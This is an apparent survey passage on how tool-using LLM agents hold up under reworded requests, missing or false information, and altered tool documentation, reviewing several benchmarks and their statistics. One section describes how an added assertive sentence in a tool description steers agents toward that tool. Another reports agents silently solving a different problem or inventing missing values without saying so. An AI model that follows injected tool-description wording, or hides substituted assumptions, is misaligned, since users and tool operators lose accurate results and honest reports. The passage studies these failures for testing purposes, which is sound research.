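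Rankings can also reverse for reasons other than missed calls. *MemToC* (2026) tests how models handle a tool result that conflicts with their own answer. Of the models tested, Qwen2.5-7B kept its original answer most often under one formulation of the questions and least often under another. In mathematics without tools, *FormInv* (2026) ranked GPT-4o joint first of nine models on one kind of paraphrase and seventh on another, while Claude Sonnet moved from seventh to third. The samples were small, though. Claude Sonnet's 16.7% failure rate on the first kind probably represents 4 of 24 items.

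### Indirect and formal requests to email agents

*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) found that the style of a user's request changed how much of the task an email agent completed. GPT-5.4 mini rewrote requests in ten styles, including direct, indirect, formal and casual, and GPT-5.4 checked that each version still asked for the same thing. The main agent, GPT-5.6 Terra, ran each task three times per style.

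Two of the benchmarks involve tools. ToolTalk has 50 conversations, and an agent succeeds only if it makes every required call and takes no incorrect action. WorkBench contributes 90 email tasks, which it scores by whether the mailbox and other records end in the right state. Changes are in percentage points:

| Style | ToolTalk success | WorkBench accuracy | WorkBench runs with no call |
|---|---|---|---|
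| Original | 52.7% | 90.7% | 0.4% |
| Direct | −2.0 | −2.6 | 0.7% |
| Casual | −4.0 | −0.4 | 0.4% |
| Emotionally charged | −8.7 | −8.5 | 1.5% |
| Formal | −13.9 | −12.2 | 12.2% |
| Indirect | −22.4 | −10.7 | 1.5% |

The direct style is a useful but imperfect baseline. Its results reflect both ordinary variation between runs and the effect of a plain rewrite, but concise, another plain style, lowered the ToolTalk score by 9 points. The loss with indirect requests was much larger than that. Indirect requests also lowered the ToolTalk scores of two other models, GPT-5.4 mini by 20 points and Kimi K2.6 by 14.

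Agents mostly left out required actions instead of taking wrong ones. On ToolTalk, the share of required calls that the agent made fell by 11 points with indirect requests and 10 with formal ones, while the rate of incorrect actions didn't clearly change. The success rate can fall by more than the share of calls made, because one missing call fails the whole conversation.

On WorkBench, formal and indirect requests led to different failures. Out of 270 runs, formal requests led to 32 more with no call and 33 more failures than the original wording, so missing calls could account for almost all of the added failures. Unwanted changes to the records also fell, from 8.9% to 4.8% of runs, probably because the agent did less. With indirect requests, the agent nearly always called a tool, but its calls matched the correct ones less well.

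That match between calls is an imperfect measure. It fell by 15 points with casual requests, more than for any other style, though accuracy barely changed. The casual requests were entirely in lowercase, so the agent may have copied lowercase values that worked but didn't match the reference calls.

### Did the rewritten requests still ask for action?

Part of the loss may come from the rewrites. Only 64 of the 90 indirect WorkBench requests passed the checks, mainly because making a request indirect often also removed the details that identify which record to change. The results still list all 90 tasks for this style. If they include the 26 that failed the checks, those tasks account for 78 runs, more than enough to explain the 29 that were lost.

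The formal requests all passed the check on meaning, but the instructions for writing them may have changed what some requests asked for. The instructions refer to questions about an email and suggest openings such as "I wanted to check...", which suit a question but could turn a command such as "delete the last email from Carlos" into a request to confirm something. If Chen and colleagues used these instructions unchanged for WorkBench, some agents may have failed because they took the new wording literally.

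Developers sometimes design models to take requests literally. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that if a user asks "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes offer suggestions without making the edits. Anthropic also says Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't infer requests the user didn't make. A model designed this way should answer some indirect requests with a question or a suggestion, so an oracle that requires the same tool call as the original prompt would be wrong.

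Changing the verb in a request can greatly affect whether a model calls a tool. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, replaced verbs such as "write" in coding requests with verbs such as "discuss". In Qwen3-8B, the average probability of starting a tool call was 85% for neutral requests and 0.4% for requests to discuss or analyze. This isn't a failure under rewording, because someone who wants to discuss a function hasn't asked for code. The main analysis included only pairs in which the swap changed the decision, so those pairs can't show how often that happens. However, the verb also changed call rates on one set of coding tasks before this filtering.

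Their experiment helps explain how wording can affect whether a model calls a tool, separately from which tool it chooses. Instructions about the call format gave the model a strong tendency to call a tool, and verbs like "discuss" suppressed that tendency. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to the decision to call. When they added this pattern at points in τ²-bench conversations where the model would have replied in text, the model started a tool call 70% of the time. Adding a random pattern of the same size never triggered a call.

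Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that agents do worse when the rewording hides the main verb. In ToolTalk, the original main verb kept its role in 65% of direct versions, 27% of formal ones and only 5% of indirect ones. But this can't be the whole explanation, because long-winded requests on WorkBench kept the main verb about as rarely as formal ones and lowered scores by only 1.9 points.

### Too many calls

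More tool calls aren't always better. Soni also included 250 tasks that need no tool, and Llama 3.1 70B called a tool in 78% of them, while most other models did so in under 2%. Stronger instructions can shift the balance between unnecessary and missed calls without fixing both. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) compared three styles of system prompt, and none gave the fewest of both. For some Claude models, Anthropic advises replacing "You MUST use this tool" with milder wording because the emphatic version can cause unnecessary calls.

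Testers should report call frequency separately for tasks that need a tool and tasks that don't. An agent that calls a tool in 80% of runs under every wording could be calling it whenever a task needs it, or it could be missing needed calls and making unnecessary ones.

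## Requests with missing, extra or wrong information

Rewording tests check whether an agent does the same thing as before. When a tester removes or falsifies information, the test instead measures whether the agent notices the gap or conflict, and whether it asks the user, looks the value up or invents one. (Irrelevant additions are an exception, because the agent should simply ignore them.)

### One booking request under two oracles

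Suppose a user writes "Book me a seat on the 9 am train from Boston to New York on June 12", and the tester deletes "on June 12". The agent has a booking tool and can also read the user's calendar, which shows a meeting in New York on the afternoon of June 12. The table scores four possible responses:

| Response | Oracle: same call as before | Oracle: credits asking |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which day the user wants to travel | Fail | Pass |
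| Finds the meeting in the calendar and books June 12 | Pass | Pass |
| Books a seat for tomorrow without checking | Fail | Fail |
| Guesses June 12 without checking | Pass | Pass, unless the scorer reads the trajectory |

The calendar entry is good evidence of the travel date but not proof, since the user may want to travel the day before. Ideally, the agent would confirm the date before buying a ticket, especially a nonrefundable one.

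Xiong and colleagues used the same-call oracle when they removed values. This oracle rewards an agent for luckily guessing a missing value and penalizes it for asking, so it can rank a reckless agent above a careful one.

Testers can also score a partial call. *HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) models incomplete requests on the logs of a phone assistant, where 76% of queries had fewer than 10 tokens (words or parts of words). Its oracle is a call with only the values the user has given so far, which in the train example would be the stations and the time. Ordinary software can then compare the call with the tool documentation, detect that the date is missing, and prompt the user for it. An agent that fills in a date fails because the correct call omits that argument.

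On complete requests, GPT-4o and the small model Ministral-8B had nearly the same accuracy, 78.7% and 78.0%. On incomplete requests, GPT-4o stayed at 78.8% while Ministral-8B fell to 32.2%. These models are old, but the results show that an agent can be good at filling in a call from a complete request and still be bad at leaving missing values blank. A small Qwen model completed 84 of 100 conversations when trained to write partial calls, and 68 when trained to decide for itself what to ask.

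### How much of the loss disappears when asking counts

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of giving agents credit for asking questions. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions, and removed the goal, the context (for example, which data source to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do. Five models attempted each version three times in each of four harnesses (the programs that run the agent's loop).

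Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate what an answer would have been worth, the researchers replaced the result of each run that asked with the average result for the same model, harness and task when nothing was missing:

$$J' = (1 - C)J + CF$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the agent asked and 0 otherwise, $J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, and $F$ is the average success with full information.

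| Information removed | Runs that asked | Observed success | Success with credit for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | n/a | 76.5% | n/a |
| Goal | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Success fell by 64 points when the goal was missing. Crediting the agent for asking questions recovers 24 of those points, or 38% of the loss, compared with 17% for missing context and 4% for missing constraints. These estimates are fairly generous because they assume that the user answers fully and that the agent then does as well as if it had known everything from the start. The oracle therefore matters a lot when the goal is missing, but most of the loss remains even then.

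An agent given a request with no goal may leave the task unfinished without asking a question. In one combination of model and harness, 112 runs with a missing goal broke no rules but didn't finish the task, and the agent asked a question in only 55 of them.

The zero for missing constraints looks like a flaw in the test, at least in part. Agents finished these tasks as often as before, but the scorer still enforced rules they hadn't been given. The agents may also be partly at fault, since a careful agent might leave secrets alone without an explicit rule. In the same combination of model and harness, 95% of these runs exposed secrets or internal data, compared with under 1% when the instructions were complete.

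How often a model asks also depends on the harness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked in 47% of runs in one harness and 3% in another, so testers who report this rate should also name the harness.

### AgentPerturb: four targets and three types of change

Xu and colleagues tested missing, redundant and incorrect information in four places: the user's request, the procedures the agent should follow, the context from earlier conversation, and the tool documentation. Combining the three types with the four places gives 12 families of change.

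Each of the ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, once unchanged and once with each of the 12 perturbations, which gave 25 clean runs and 300 perturbed runs per benchmark. APEX-Agents has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon has long tasks across ordinary software applications and grades each task as pass or fail. When information was missing, the agent could ask a simulated user for it. Otherwise the benchmark's usual scoring applied.

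| Model | APEX-Agents, clean → perturbed | Relative loss | Toolathlon, clean → perturbed | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

The relative losses suggest that performance fell slightly more on Toolathlon than on APEX-Agents. In points, though, the average loss was 15.3 on APEX-Agents and only 6.6 on Toolathlon, where the models started with lower scores.

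Clean scores did not reliably predict robustness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score on APEX-Agents but lost almost half of it under perturbation, while the closely related DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 84.0 to 80.3. Success rates also don't measure the extra work that perturbations can cause. For Hunyuan-3-High, the only model whose token use the researchers analyzed, successful perturbed runs used 73% more tokens on average than successful clean ones. The median barely changed, so a few very long runs caused the increase.

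Missing information in the user's request was by far the most damaging perturbation family on Toolathlon. On APEX-Agents, several families did similar damage, with incorrect procedures doing slightly more than the others. Redundant information was the most damaging individual type on APEX-Agents, which is some evidence that padding can distract agents in long professional tasks.

AgentPerturb's labels are broader than they sound. The model that wrote the changes could remove information from a request by dropping an essential fact, the required answer format or the folder to work in. A user who doesn't mention a folder may not have one in mind, so the agent has less reason to suspect a gap. For "incorrect" requests, the model was told to add typos and self-corrections and change capitalization, but not to change any value. AgentPerturb therefore shows little about how agents handle a request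 that contains a false fact.

### What 25 tasks can support

On Toolathlon, one clean task is worth four points. Claude Opus 5 passed 8 of 25 clean tasks and lost 3.7 points under perturbation, so one fewer clean pass would have erased the loss. GPT-5.6-Sol's loss of 4.3 points is also about one task. (Its clean score of 34.0 would be 8.5 tasks. It fits 17 passes in two runs of all 25, although the paper describes only one run per task.)

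There is no repeat-run baseline, but it's easy to see how large chance effects could be. Suppose a model passes three of the 25 tasks half the time and its other results never vary. The clean score then has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{3 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}}{25} \approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

Neither model's Toolathlon loss is clearly distinguishable from chance variation, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 41-point loss on APEX-Agents is far too large to be due to chance. The average losses are also hard to attribute to chance, because all ten models lost points on both benchmarks.

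The finding about missing user information is less certain. It comes from the five models with separate scores for each family on both benchmarks. On average, they passed only 25.6% of the 25 clean Toolathlon tasks, or six or seven each, so a few tasks that became impossible without asking the user could make one family dominate the results. The researchers
 also chose the 25 tasks from Toolathlon's 79 because they could finish every run on them within their computing budget, rather than at random. A different 25 might well produce a different ranking of the families.

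### Do agents notice the problem?

Xu and colleagues also read 30 trajectories in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after passing the clean version. In 27, the agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong. In two, it briefly expressed doubt, and in one, it identified a problem, concluded that it couldn't continue, and stopped without asking the user. The most common first error, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps.

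In the acquisition task described earlier, the tester had deleted the buyer's multiple of 17.1 from the notes. The agent multiplied the remaining two figures, 4.5 and 466, and reported 2,097 million dollars, which is the purchase price rather than the added value the user wanted. It didn't ask for the missing multiple, look it up in the slide deck or invent one. An agent can therefore respond to missing information by solving a different problem without saying so, and an audit that looks only for invented values would miss this.

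These 30 cases don't show how often agents notice problems in general. The researchers read only failures, so they left out any run in which the agent noticed the gap and recovered. The audit also covers only one model and can detect only doubts the agent wrote down. It includes just 10 failures from APEX-Agents, which is hard to reconcile with a 41-point drop over 300 runs.

The 20 Toolathlon failures fit the published scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 7 clean tasks, which had 7 × 12 = 84 perturbed versions. If 20 of those failed, 64 passed, and 64 out of 300 is 21.3%, almost exactly the reported 21.4%. So there were practically no passes among the 216 perturbed versions of tasks the model had failed without perturbation. If its results varied a lot between runs, a few of those should have passed by luck. Its drop in score on Toolathlon is therefore probably a real effect of the perturbations,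 assuming the list of failures is complete.

### Missing and false facts over many turns

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger sample and includes a direct comparison with changes of wording. The researchers turned 620 science and mathematics problems into scripted conversations of 3 to 13 turns, in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Eight models completed each condition three times, using tools when a problem required them.

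The researchers label their 13 perturbations by the stage of work they affect: U for understanding the problem, E for evidence, R for reasoning and C for conclusions. The U and E groups are the relevant ones here:

| Code | Change | Average accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | A different term for the same concept | 5.2 |
| U2 | Different units for the same quantity | 5.5 |
| U3 | Renamed or reused symbols | 5.6 |
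| U4 | A necessary condition omitted | 21.5 |
| E1 | A false premise added | 25.6 |
| E2 | A claim attributed to the wrong source | 11.2 |
| E3 | Corrupted data | 44.5 |
| E4 | Conflicting sources | 5.7 |

Omitting a condition reduced accuracy about four times as much as changing the terms, units or symbols did. With this many problems and repeats, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

In one example of U4, the user asks for the age of a piece of fossil wood. The original conversation gives the carbon-14 activity of living wood as 15.3 decays per minute. When that figure was removed, the agent used 15.0 without saying it was an assumption, and its estimate changed from about 15,400 to 15,200 years. An invented value is particularly hard to detect when the result looks this reasonable.

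Agents handled visible conflicts between sources (E4) much better than corrupted data (E3). In an example of E4, a false summary appeared alongside the original records, so the agent could see the disagreement and had a basis for deciding which to trust. In an example of E3, a table listed one genetic variant under the wrong class. The difference in performance makes sense, because a plausible false value may contain no sign that it is false.

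The scoring probably exaggerates the losses from missing and corrupted information. Responses were always scored against the original answer, and the conversations were scripted, with no user to supply a missing value. An agent that asked for the activity of living wood would have received the next scripted question instead. If no other column or source reveals the error in a corrupted table, an agent could recover the right answer only by luck. One E1 example tells the agent to assume that negative values mean higher gene activity in patients, when positive values mean that in the data. The agent should object, but following an explicit instruction is different from failing to notice an error.

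Agents rarely stopped. With corrupted data, accuracy fell by 44.5 points, but the share of turns in which the agent advanced the task fell by only about 2 points. Errors also tended to last. Across all 13 perturbations, 83% of the effects that spread beyond the turn where they first appeared were still present at the end.

### Asking often and asking well

Agents vary widely in how often they ask the user for missing information, even when they have a tool for doing so. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models such a tool and ran each in 100 sessions of underspecified office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

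A low rate isn't necessarily a fault, because some gaps don't matter. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked this by running agents several times on each shortened task. They called the missing information critical if agents always failed and benign if agents reliably succeeded. They also removed cases where the shortened request was a valid new task. For example, "Find me all users" is a complete request even if the original asked only for users aged 18 to 34. Running the tasks is more reliable than having a model judge whether a detail is necessary, but the results depend on which agents are used.

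In tool-use tasks run by Pu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 60.5% of tasks with one piece of information removed and 38.7% with two removed. When it had a tool for asking questions, it succeeded on 73.7% and 80.6%. The starting scores are low partly because the researchers chose half of the tasks from those where agents had always failed. The gains are more informative, and they show that asking can recover much of the loss. The researchers also found that vague wording such as "the file" can be worse than a deletion, because agents often make a confident wrong assumption instead of noticing that something is missing.

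If the oracle accepts any question as a pass, an agent can pass by always asking. *AgentAbstain* (2026) therefore pairs each case where the agent should ask with a similar one where it should act, so needless questions also count as errors.

Agents also need to ask about the facts that matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 planning tasks in which a simulated person knew facts missing from the records, such as that a vehicle had to be back by 10:00. Each important fact was paired with one that sounded just as important but didn't affect the best plan, such as a return time for a different vehicle. The four models uncovered 39 to 52% of the important facts and 32 to 41% of the others, so their questions were only slightly better than indiscriminate ones.

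When agents lacked some of the facts, their first plans were unworkable in 58 to 98% of tasks, compared with 5 to 28% when they had all of them. Part of this gap comes from a strict rule under which the simulated person answers only questions about a specific object. A general question such as "Any other constraints?" gets no useful answer, though a real dispatcher would probably respond to it.

Simulated users can also be too helpful. After an agent made a wrong plan, human participants left out the fact needed to correct it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. But one agent's first plans failed less often with people (33%) than with the simulated user (49%), so simulated users can make an agent look either better or worse than it would with people. Testers who give agents credit for asking questions should therefore check the simulated user against some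 real conversations before counting a recovered task as a success.

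## Changes to tool documentation and the list of tools

A tool's name and description mainly influence which tool the agent chooses, while the types, descriptions and examples of its arguments mainly influence the values the agent sends. In the study of fifteen perturbations, for instance, false data types caused far more badly formatted values than any other change.

Testers make four kinds of change here, which the humidity tool can illustrate:

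| Change | Example | What a sound agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Reword the description, reorder the tools, or rename the tool `humidity.get_forecast` | Make the same call, using the new name if there is one |
| Information lost | Delete the description of `location` | Usually make the same call, since the argument's name is a good clue |
| Information false | Describe `location` as a ZIP code when the tool needs a city | Follow the documentation, then correct the call if the return shows a problem |
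| Similar tool added | Add `weather.humidity_current` | Make the same call, unless the new tool serves the request equally well |

An agent should keep working correctly after nearly all neutral changes. How many of the other changes it should handle depends on the information left in the text.

### Uninformative names and misleading names

An early test of this kind gave tools and arguments increasingly bad names. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RoTBench*, took 105 requests and scored only the first call. Their oracle treats a tool's name as a mere label, so the correct tool is always the one whose description fits the request. The table shows how often GPT-4, the six tested models on average, and people chose the correct tool:

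| Names | GPT-4 | Six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0% | 70.2% | 88.6% |
| Misspelled | 77.1% | 64.8% | 88.6% |
| Reversed or random | 84.3% | 66.0% | 88.6% |
| Shuffled, or with new arguments added | 60.0% | 52.1% | 85.7% |
| Mixture of the above | 58.1% | 49.8% | 85.7% |

The researchers emphasize GPT-4's fall from 80.0% to 58.1%. But meaningless tool names didn't hurt GPT-4 at all. Its score fell sharply only when tools were given each other's names, which made the names misleading. For example, a currency converter might be called `Get_Weather`.

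The effect of shuffling is probably larger than the table suggests. Each of the three middle rows combines 105 cases with changed tool names and 105 with changed arguments, and changes to arguments barely affected which tool the models chose. If GPT-4 was still right in 80% of the argument cases, its accuracy $x$ with shuffled tool names satisfies

$$\frac{x + 80}{2} = 60$$

so it was right only about 40% of the time.

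GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 75% to 59% with misspelled tool names, but only to 70% with reversed or random ones. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the model's habit of correcting errors. For example, if the documentation lists `Get_Wether`, the model may call `Get_Weather`, which doesn't exist. An application can easily catch this by rejecting unknown names and letting the model try again, so the error matters less in practice than the score suggests.

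### Missing descriptions

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, removed descriptions and left the names in place. (This is a different team from the one that tested fifteen perturbations.) They used 212 ToolBench tasks whose tools all worked, had GPT-4 write complete documentation for them, and then deleted parts of it. The figures are the shares of tasks completed:

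| Documentation | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64.9% | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| No tool descriptions | 62.8% | 57.8% | 58.0% |
| No argument descriptions | 63.1% | 54.9% | 56.1% |
| Neither | 62.4% | 56.9% | 55.1% |

These losses are surprisingly small given the paper's title. Deleting every description lowered scores by five points on average. The names evidently contain most of the information, which fits the results for shuffled names.

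Argument descriptions mattered more than tool descriptions for all nine models except GPT-4o. This makes sense, because you can tell what a tool does from a name like `humidity_forecast`, but not whether its `location` argument accepts a state. But the differences for individual models are too small to rely on. Qwen2.5-72B did two points better with no descriptions than with only the argument descriptions missing, which is most likely noise, and GPT-4o's total loss of 2.5 points is about five tasks. The average is more reliable because all nine models lost accuracy when both kinds of description were removed.

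The fifteen-perturbation study found more damage from a similar deletion, but it counted faulty arguments, whereas *More Vulnerable than You Think* counted completed tasks. An agent that omits an argument can still complete the task if it reads the error message and tries again.

### Order, tone and self-promotion

Descriptions matter more when two tools could do the job. This is increasingly common because of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent use tools from many independent developers. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested whether a developer can win more calls just by editing a description. (They later changed the title to *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable*.)

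One study took 258 BFCL tasks with one tool each and added a second copy of the tool to each task, identical except for a number at the end of its name. It then edited the description of one copy and counted how often the model called each copy correctly.

With no edit at all, position decided almost everything. GPT-4.1 called the first copy correctly in 80.2% of tasks and the second in 13.6%. It called at least one correctly in 81.0%, so it must have called both in

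$$80.2 + 13.6 - 81.0 = 12.8\%$$

and the second copy alone in only 0.8%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second copy. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every later comparison in both orders. Any tester who adds a similar tool should do the same, or the effect of its position will look like an effect of its description.

The table gives the share of tasks in which the model correctly called the edited copy and the original:

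| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1, edited and original | Qwen2.5-7B, edited and original |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | 50.6%, 45.7% | 37.4%, 38.0% |
| "Trusted by OpenAI." | 55.2%, 42.2% | 39.0%, 36.8% |
| Usage example added | 47.3%, 41.9% | 46.7%, 29.3% |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 79.7%, 18.6% | 47.7%, 27.1% |
| Assertive sentence | 78.3%, 10.5% | 66.9%, 8.5% |
| Several edits combined | 75.6%, 6.2% | 69.6%, 6.2% |

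The assertive sentence calls the tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and says the model should call it whenever possible. With this sentence added, both models used the edited copy more than seven times as often as the original. Changing the tone, which is close to pure paraphrase, had almost no effect.

Qwen2.5-7B split evenly between the two copies because it kept taking whichever came first, and each copy came first half the time. With the assertive sentence, it chose the edited copy in roughly three quarters of the tasks where that copy came second.

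A higher ratio also does not always mean that the model called the edited copy in more tasks. Combining the edits raised GPT-4.1's ratio from about 7 to 12 because the model stopped calling both copies. It called only the original in 5.0% of tasks with the combined description, compared with 0.6% with the assertive sentence alone.

Nine other models, including Qwen2.5-7B, also favored the copy with the assertive sentence. Across all ten, the edited copy averaged 81.8% and the original 7.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini, the only model described as focused on reasoning, never called the original correctly, so reasoning before a call did not protect against the edit here.

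Whether these results count as failures depends on the oracle. The two copies of the tool do the same thing, so a call to either serves the user, and the share of tasks with at least one correct call fell only slightly (from 81.0% to 78.9% for GPT-4.1 with the assertive sentence). Scoring against an answer key that listed only the original would have shown a large drop in accuracy.

The choice is also partly defensible. If two tools look identical and one's documentation includes a request to use it, the agent has no reason to refuse. Active maintenance is a reasonable tiebreaker. But the same sentence might also lead agents to choose a worse or more expensive tool, which this experiment didn't test. Faghih and colleagues argue that training models to ignore such wording can't fully solve the problem, because nothing guarantees that a description matches what the tool does. They propose giving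 agents records of each tool's past behavior, which other agents could supply through a trusted third party.

Reformatting an entry is another neutral change, since a developer could write the same entry as JSON, XML or a Python function. Version 4 of BFCL, which the Gorilla project at Berkeley announced in July 2025, tests models for format sensitivity. This test doesn't count toward the overall score, so a model can rank high on the leaderboard and still be sensitive to format.

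### Related tools on the list

Some agents have access to over a thousand tools. Their developers usually add a search step that shortlists the few most relevant to each request, so the agent sees tools that resemble one another. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor simulated such shortlists by adding tools to the same 200 BFCL tasks they used for rewording. One model wrote requests related to the original, another wrote tools that could fulfill them, and a filter removed near-duplicates of existing tools. The average list grew from 2.7 tools to 5.6.

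All nine models lost between 1% and 8% of their original accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B passed 193 tasks, down from 195, and Granite 3.1 8B passed 174, down from 189. Most errors were wrong tools or wrong arguments, and some models also made two calls where one was enough.

One of the researchers' examples shows why even these modest figures may be too high. Asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, an agent with the longer list called `football_league.ranking("premier league")`. The answer key required `sports_ranking("Manchester United", "premier league")`. The agent's call is less direct, but it returns the whole league table, which includes the team's position. Adding a tool can add an acceptable call, and a filter that removes only near-identical tools won't prevent this, so the answer key has to be updated when tools are added.

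Chance matters here as well. The researchers noticed that some tasks that had failed with the short list passed with the long one, and their error breakdown allows a rough count for Llama 3.3 70B. Its percentages fit 13 new failures, but its total fell by only 8, so about 5 tasks must have gone from fail to pass. If the extra tools had no effect, each of these 18 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the net change would have a standard deviation of

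$$\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2 \text{ tasks}$$

A loss of 8 is about 1.9 standard deviations, which is suggestive but not conclusive for one model. All nine models lost accuracy, which is better evidence that the effect is real.

### AgentRobustBench's results for tool lists and metadata

AgentRobustBench is the most extensive test of these changes. It applies 22 kinds of perturbation to 199 tasks from five older benchmarks, including BFCL and RoTBench. Four kinds reword text, six add tools, six add misleading names or claims about a tool's cost or speed, and six simulate errors that occur when a tool runs. Zhou and colleagues tie each kind to a bug report or a published study, though they acknowledge that four of the matches are loose.

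The losses below, in percentage points, are averages recomputed from their detailed results. The task counts for the last three rows are inferred from the published accuracies:

| Change | Tasks per kind | Average loss, 21 models | Loss, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions reworded | 199 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Argument descriptions reworded | 199 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Related tools added | 199 | 8.5 | 12.1 |
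| Tool with a duplicate name added (five kinds) | 125–133 | 17 | 17 |
| Cost or speed claims (four kinds) | 102 | 31 | 13 |
| Cost or speed claims with abbreviated names (two kinds) | 144 | 55 | 60 |

Rewording the documentation was harmless, in line with the small effect of tone on GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. In the paper's summary figures, which combine the remaining rows, the loss was about 15 points for changes to the tool list and 41 for misleading metadata. Larger models weren't reliably better. LoopTool-32B lost 51 points to misleading metadata, compared with 43 for its 8B version.

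The duplicate-name tests have an uncertain connection to the bug that inspired them. In the bug report, two servers registered tools with the same name and OpenAI's agent software froze, which is a fault in the software rather than a wrong choice by a model. The benchmark instead gives the agent two entries with the same name, such as `AddAgenda`, one of which has missing or wrong arguments. In one variant both entries have the correct description, so the agent can only judge which arguments look more plausible. It also can't specify which entry it means, because a call contains only a name and values. An application should reject such a list before passing it to a model.

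The baseline is another problem. Clean accuracy covers all 199 tasks, but the tests in the last three rows cover only some of them. For example, o4-mini passed 141 of the 199 clean tasks, and the cost and speed tests used only 102 of them. Its clean accuracy on those 102 could be as low as 43%, if it passed all 97 of the others, or as high as 100%, if it failed most of them. It scored 58% with the cost and speed claims, so the true effect could be anything from a gain of 14 points to a loss of 42. These are extremes, but the 13-point loss isn't a reliable estimate. The result for abbreviated names is much more reliable, since even the most favorable split leaves a loss of about 49 points. Recomputing clean accuracy on the matching tasks would settle the matter.

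### What the metadata tests ask of the agent

In a typical cost test, Zhou and colleagues add a near-copy of the correct tool and text about what the tools cost. In their examples, they also add a sentence to the request, such as "Use the cheapest available tool if possible." The test therefore changes two inputs at once, and the agent has to compare prices, which the clean task never required.

Many of the models don't seem to have compared the two copies. A model that chose between them at random and otherwise did as well as before would score about 33% on average. The 21 models averaged 31% when the wrong copy's name could contain a word like "Budget" or "Fast", and 41% when it had a neutral ending. o4-mini did far better, scoring about 58% in both cases, so the task is at least partly solvable.

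The tests with abbreviated names differ because the scorer accepts only the newly added tool, as in the Brazil case described earlier, even though the original is still on the list and the request may not mention cost or speed. The models averaged 11% on these tests. Excluding them reduces the average loss from misleading metadata from 41 points to 31, and o4-mini's from 33 to 13. A large part of the benchmark's biggest effect therefore comes from tests in which the original call may still have been acceptable.

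### Is a wrong choice after false documentation the agent's fault?

It is reasonable to blame an agent for an error only if the agent could have discovered it by reading or easily checking something available to it. Three of the bug reports that Zhou and colleagues collected show how much this varies.

The documentation for a log-search tool gave "1h ago" as a default start time, but the software accepted only forms such as "-1h". Agents followed the documentation and sent "1h ago", so the first failed call is the developer's fault. If the tool returns a clear error and the agent sends "1h ago" again, the second failure is the agent's fault.

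τ-bench had a tool named `search_onestop_flight` whose description said it found direct flights. Here the agent can see the contradiction before it calls anything, though not which half is true. Treating the description as correct, as RoTBench does, would be a mistake in this case, because the tool really did return flights with one stop. The agent should try the tool and look at the flights it gets back.

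The third report concerns a network inventory with a misleadingly described filter. Agents that used the filter got every record instead of the ones they wanted, with no error message. The documentation didn't reveal the problem, but an agent that asked for the devices at one site and received devices from several could have noticed it.

The same reasoning applies to the cost tests, where the paper's account is ambiguous. In its list of perturbations, the correct tool has a misleading description. In its analysis of errors, models chose a tool with an efficient-sounding name even though the description gave a higher cost. In the first case, the agent may have had no way to choose correctly, and the failure is due more to the documentation than to the model. In the second, the agent made a real error, because it had the information and ignored it.

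An agent can fail because a tool's description is false and nothing reveals the error, or because the agent missed a clue that was there. The customer gets the wrong result in both cases, so the total failure rate still matters to a company running the agent. But the first kind of failure has to be fixed by correcting the description, which helps every model, because a better model would have no clue to notice either. A test can separate the two kinds by letting the agent see what its first call returns and scoring the next call as well.

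## Changes to what tools return

A tool's return is often an agent's best chance to notice that a description was false or an argument was wrong. But the return can be late, damaged or false, and in a chain of calls a bad return can cause errors in the next call.

Testers change what tools return in four ways. A change of form alters the layout but keeps the content. Damage removes or garbles part of the data, an error replaces the data with an error message, and false content replaces a true value with a wrong one.

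Suppose the agent needs two tools to answer the Miami humidity request. The first, `find_station`, returns an ID and the first date with a forecast:

```json
{"station_id": "4471", "city": "Miami", "forecast_from": "2026-06-10"}
```

The agent copies both values into its second call:

```json
{
  "name": "station_forecast",
  "arguments": {"station_id": "4471", "start_date": "2026-06-10", "days": 7}
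}
```

Each kind of change can break this second call in a different way:

| Kind | First return | How the second call can break | What the agent should do |
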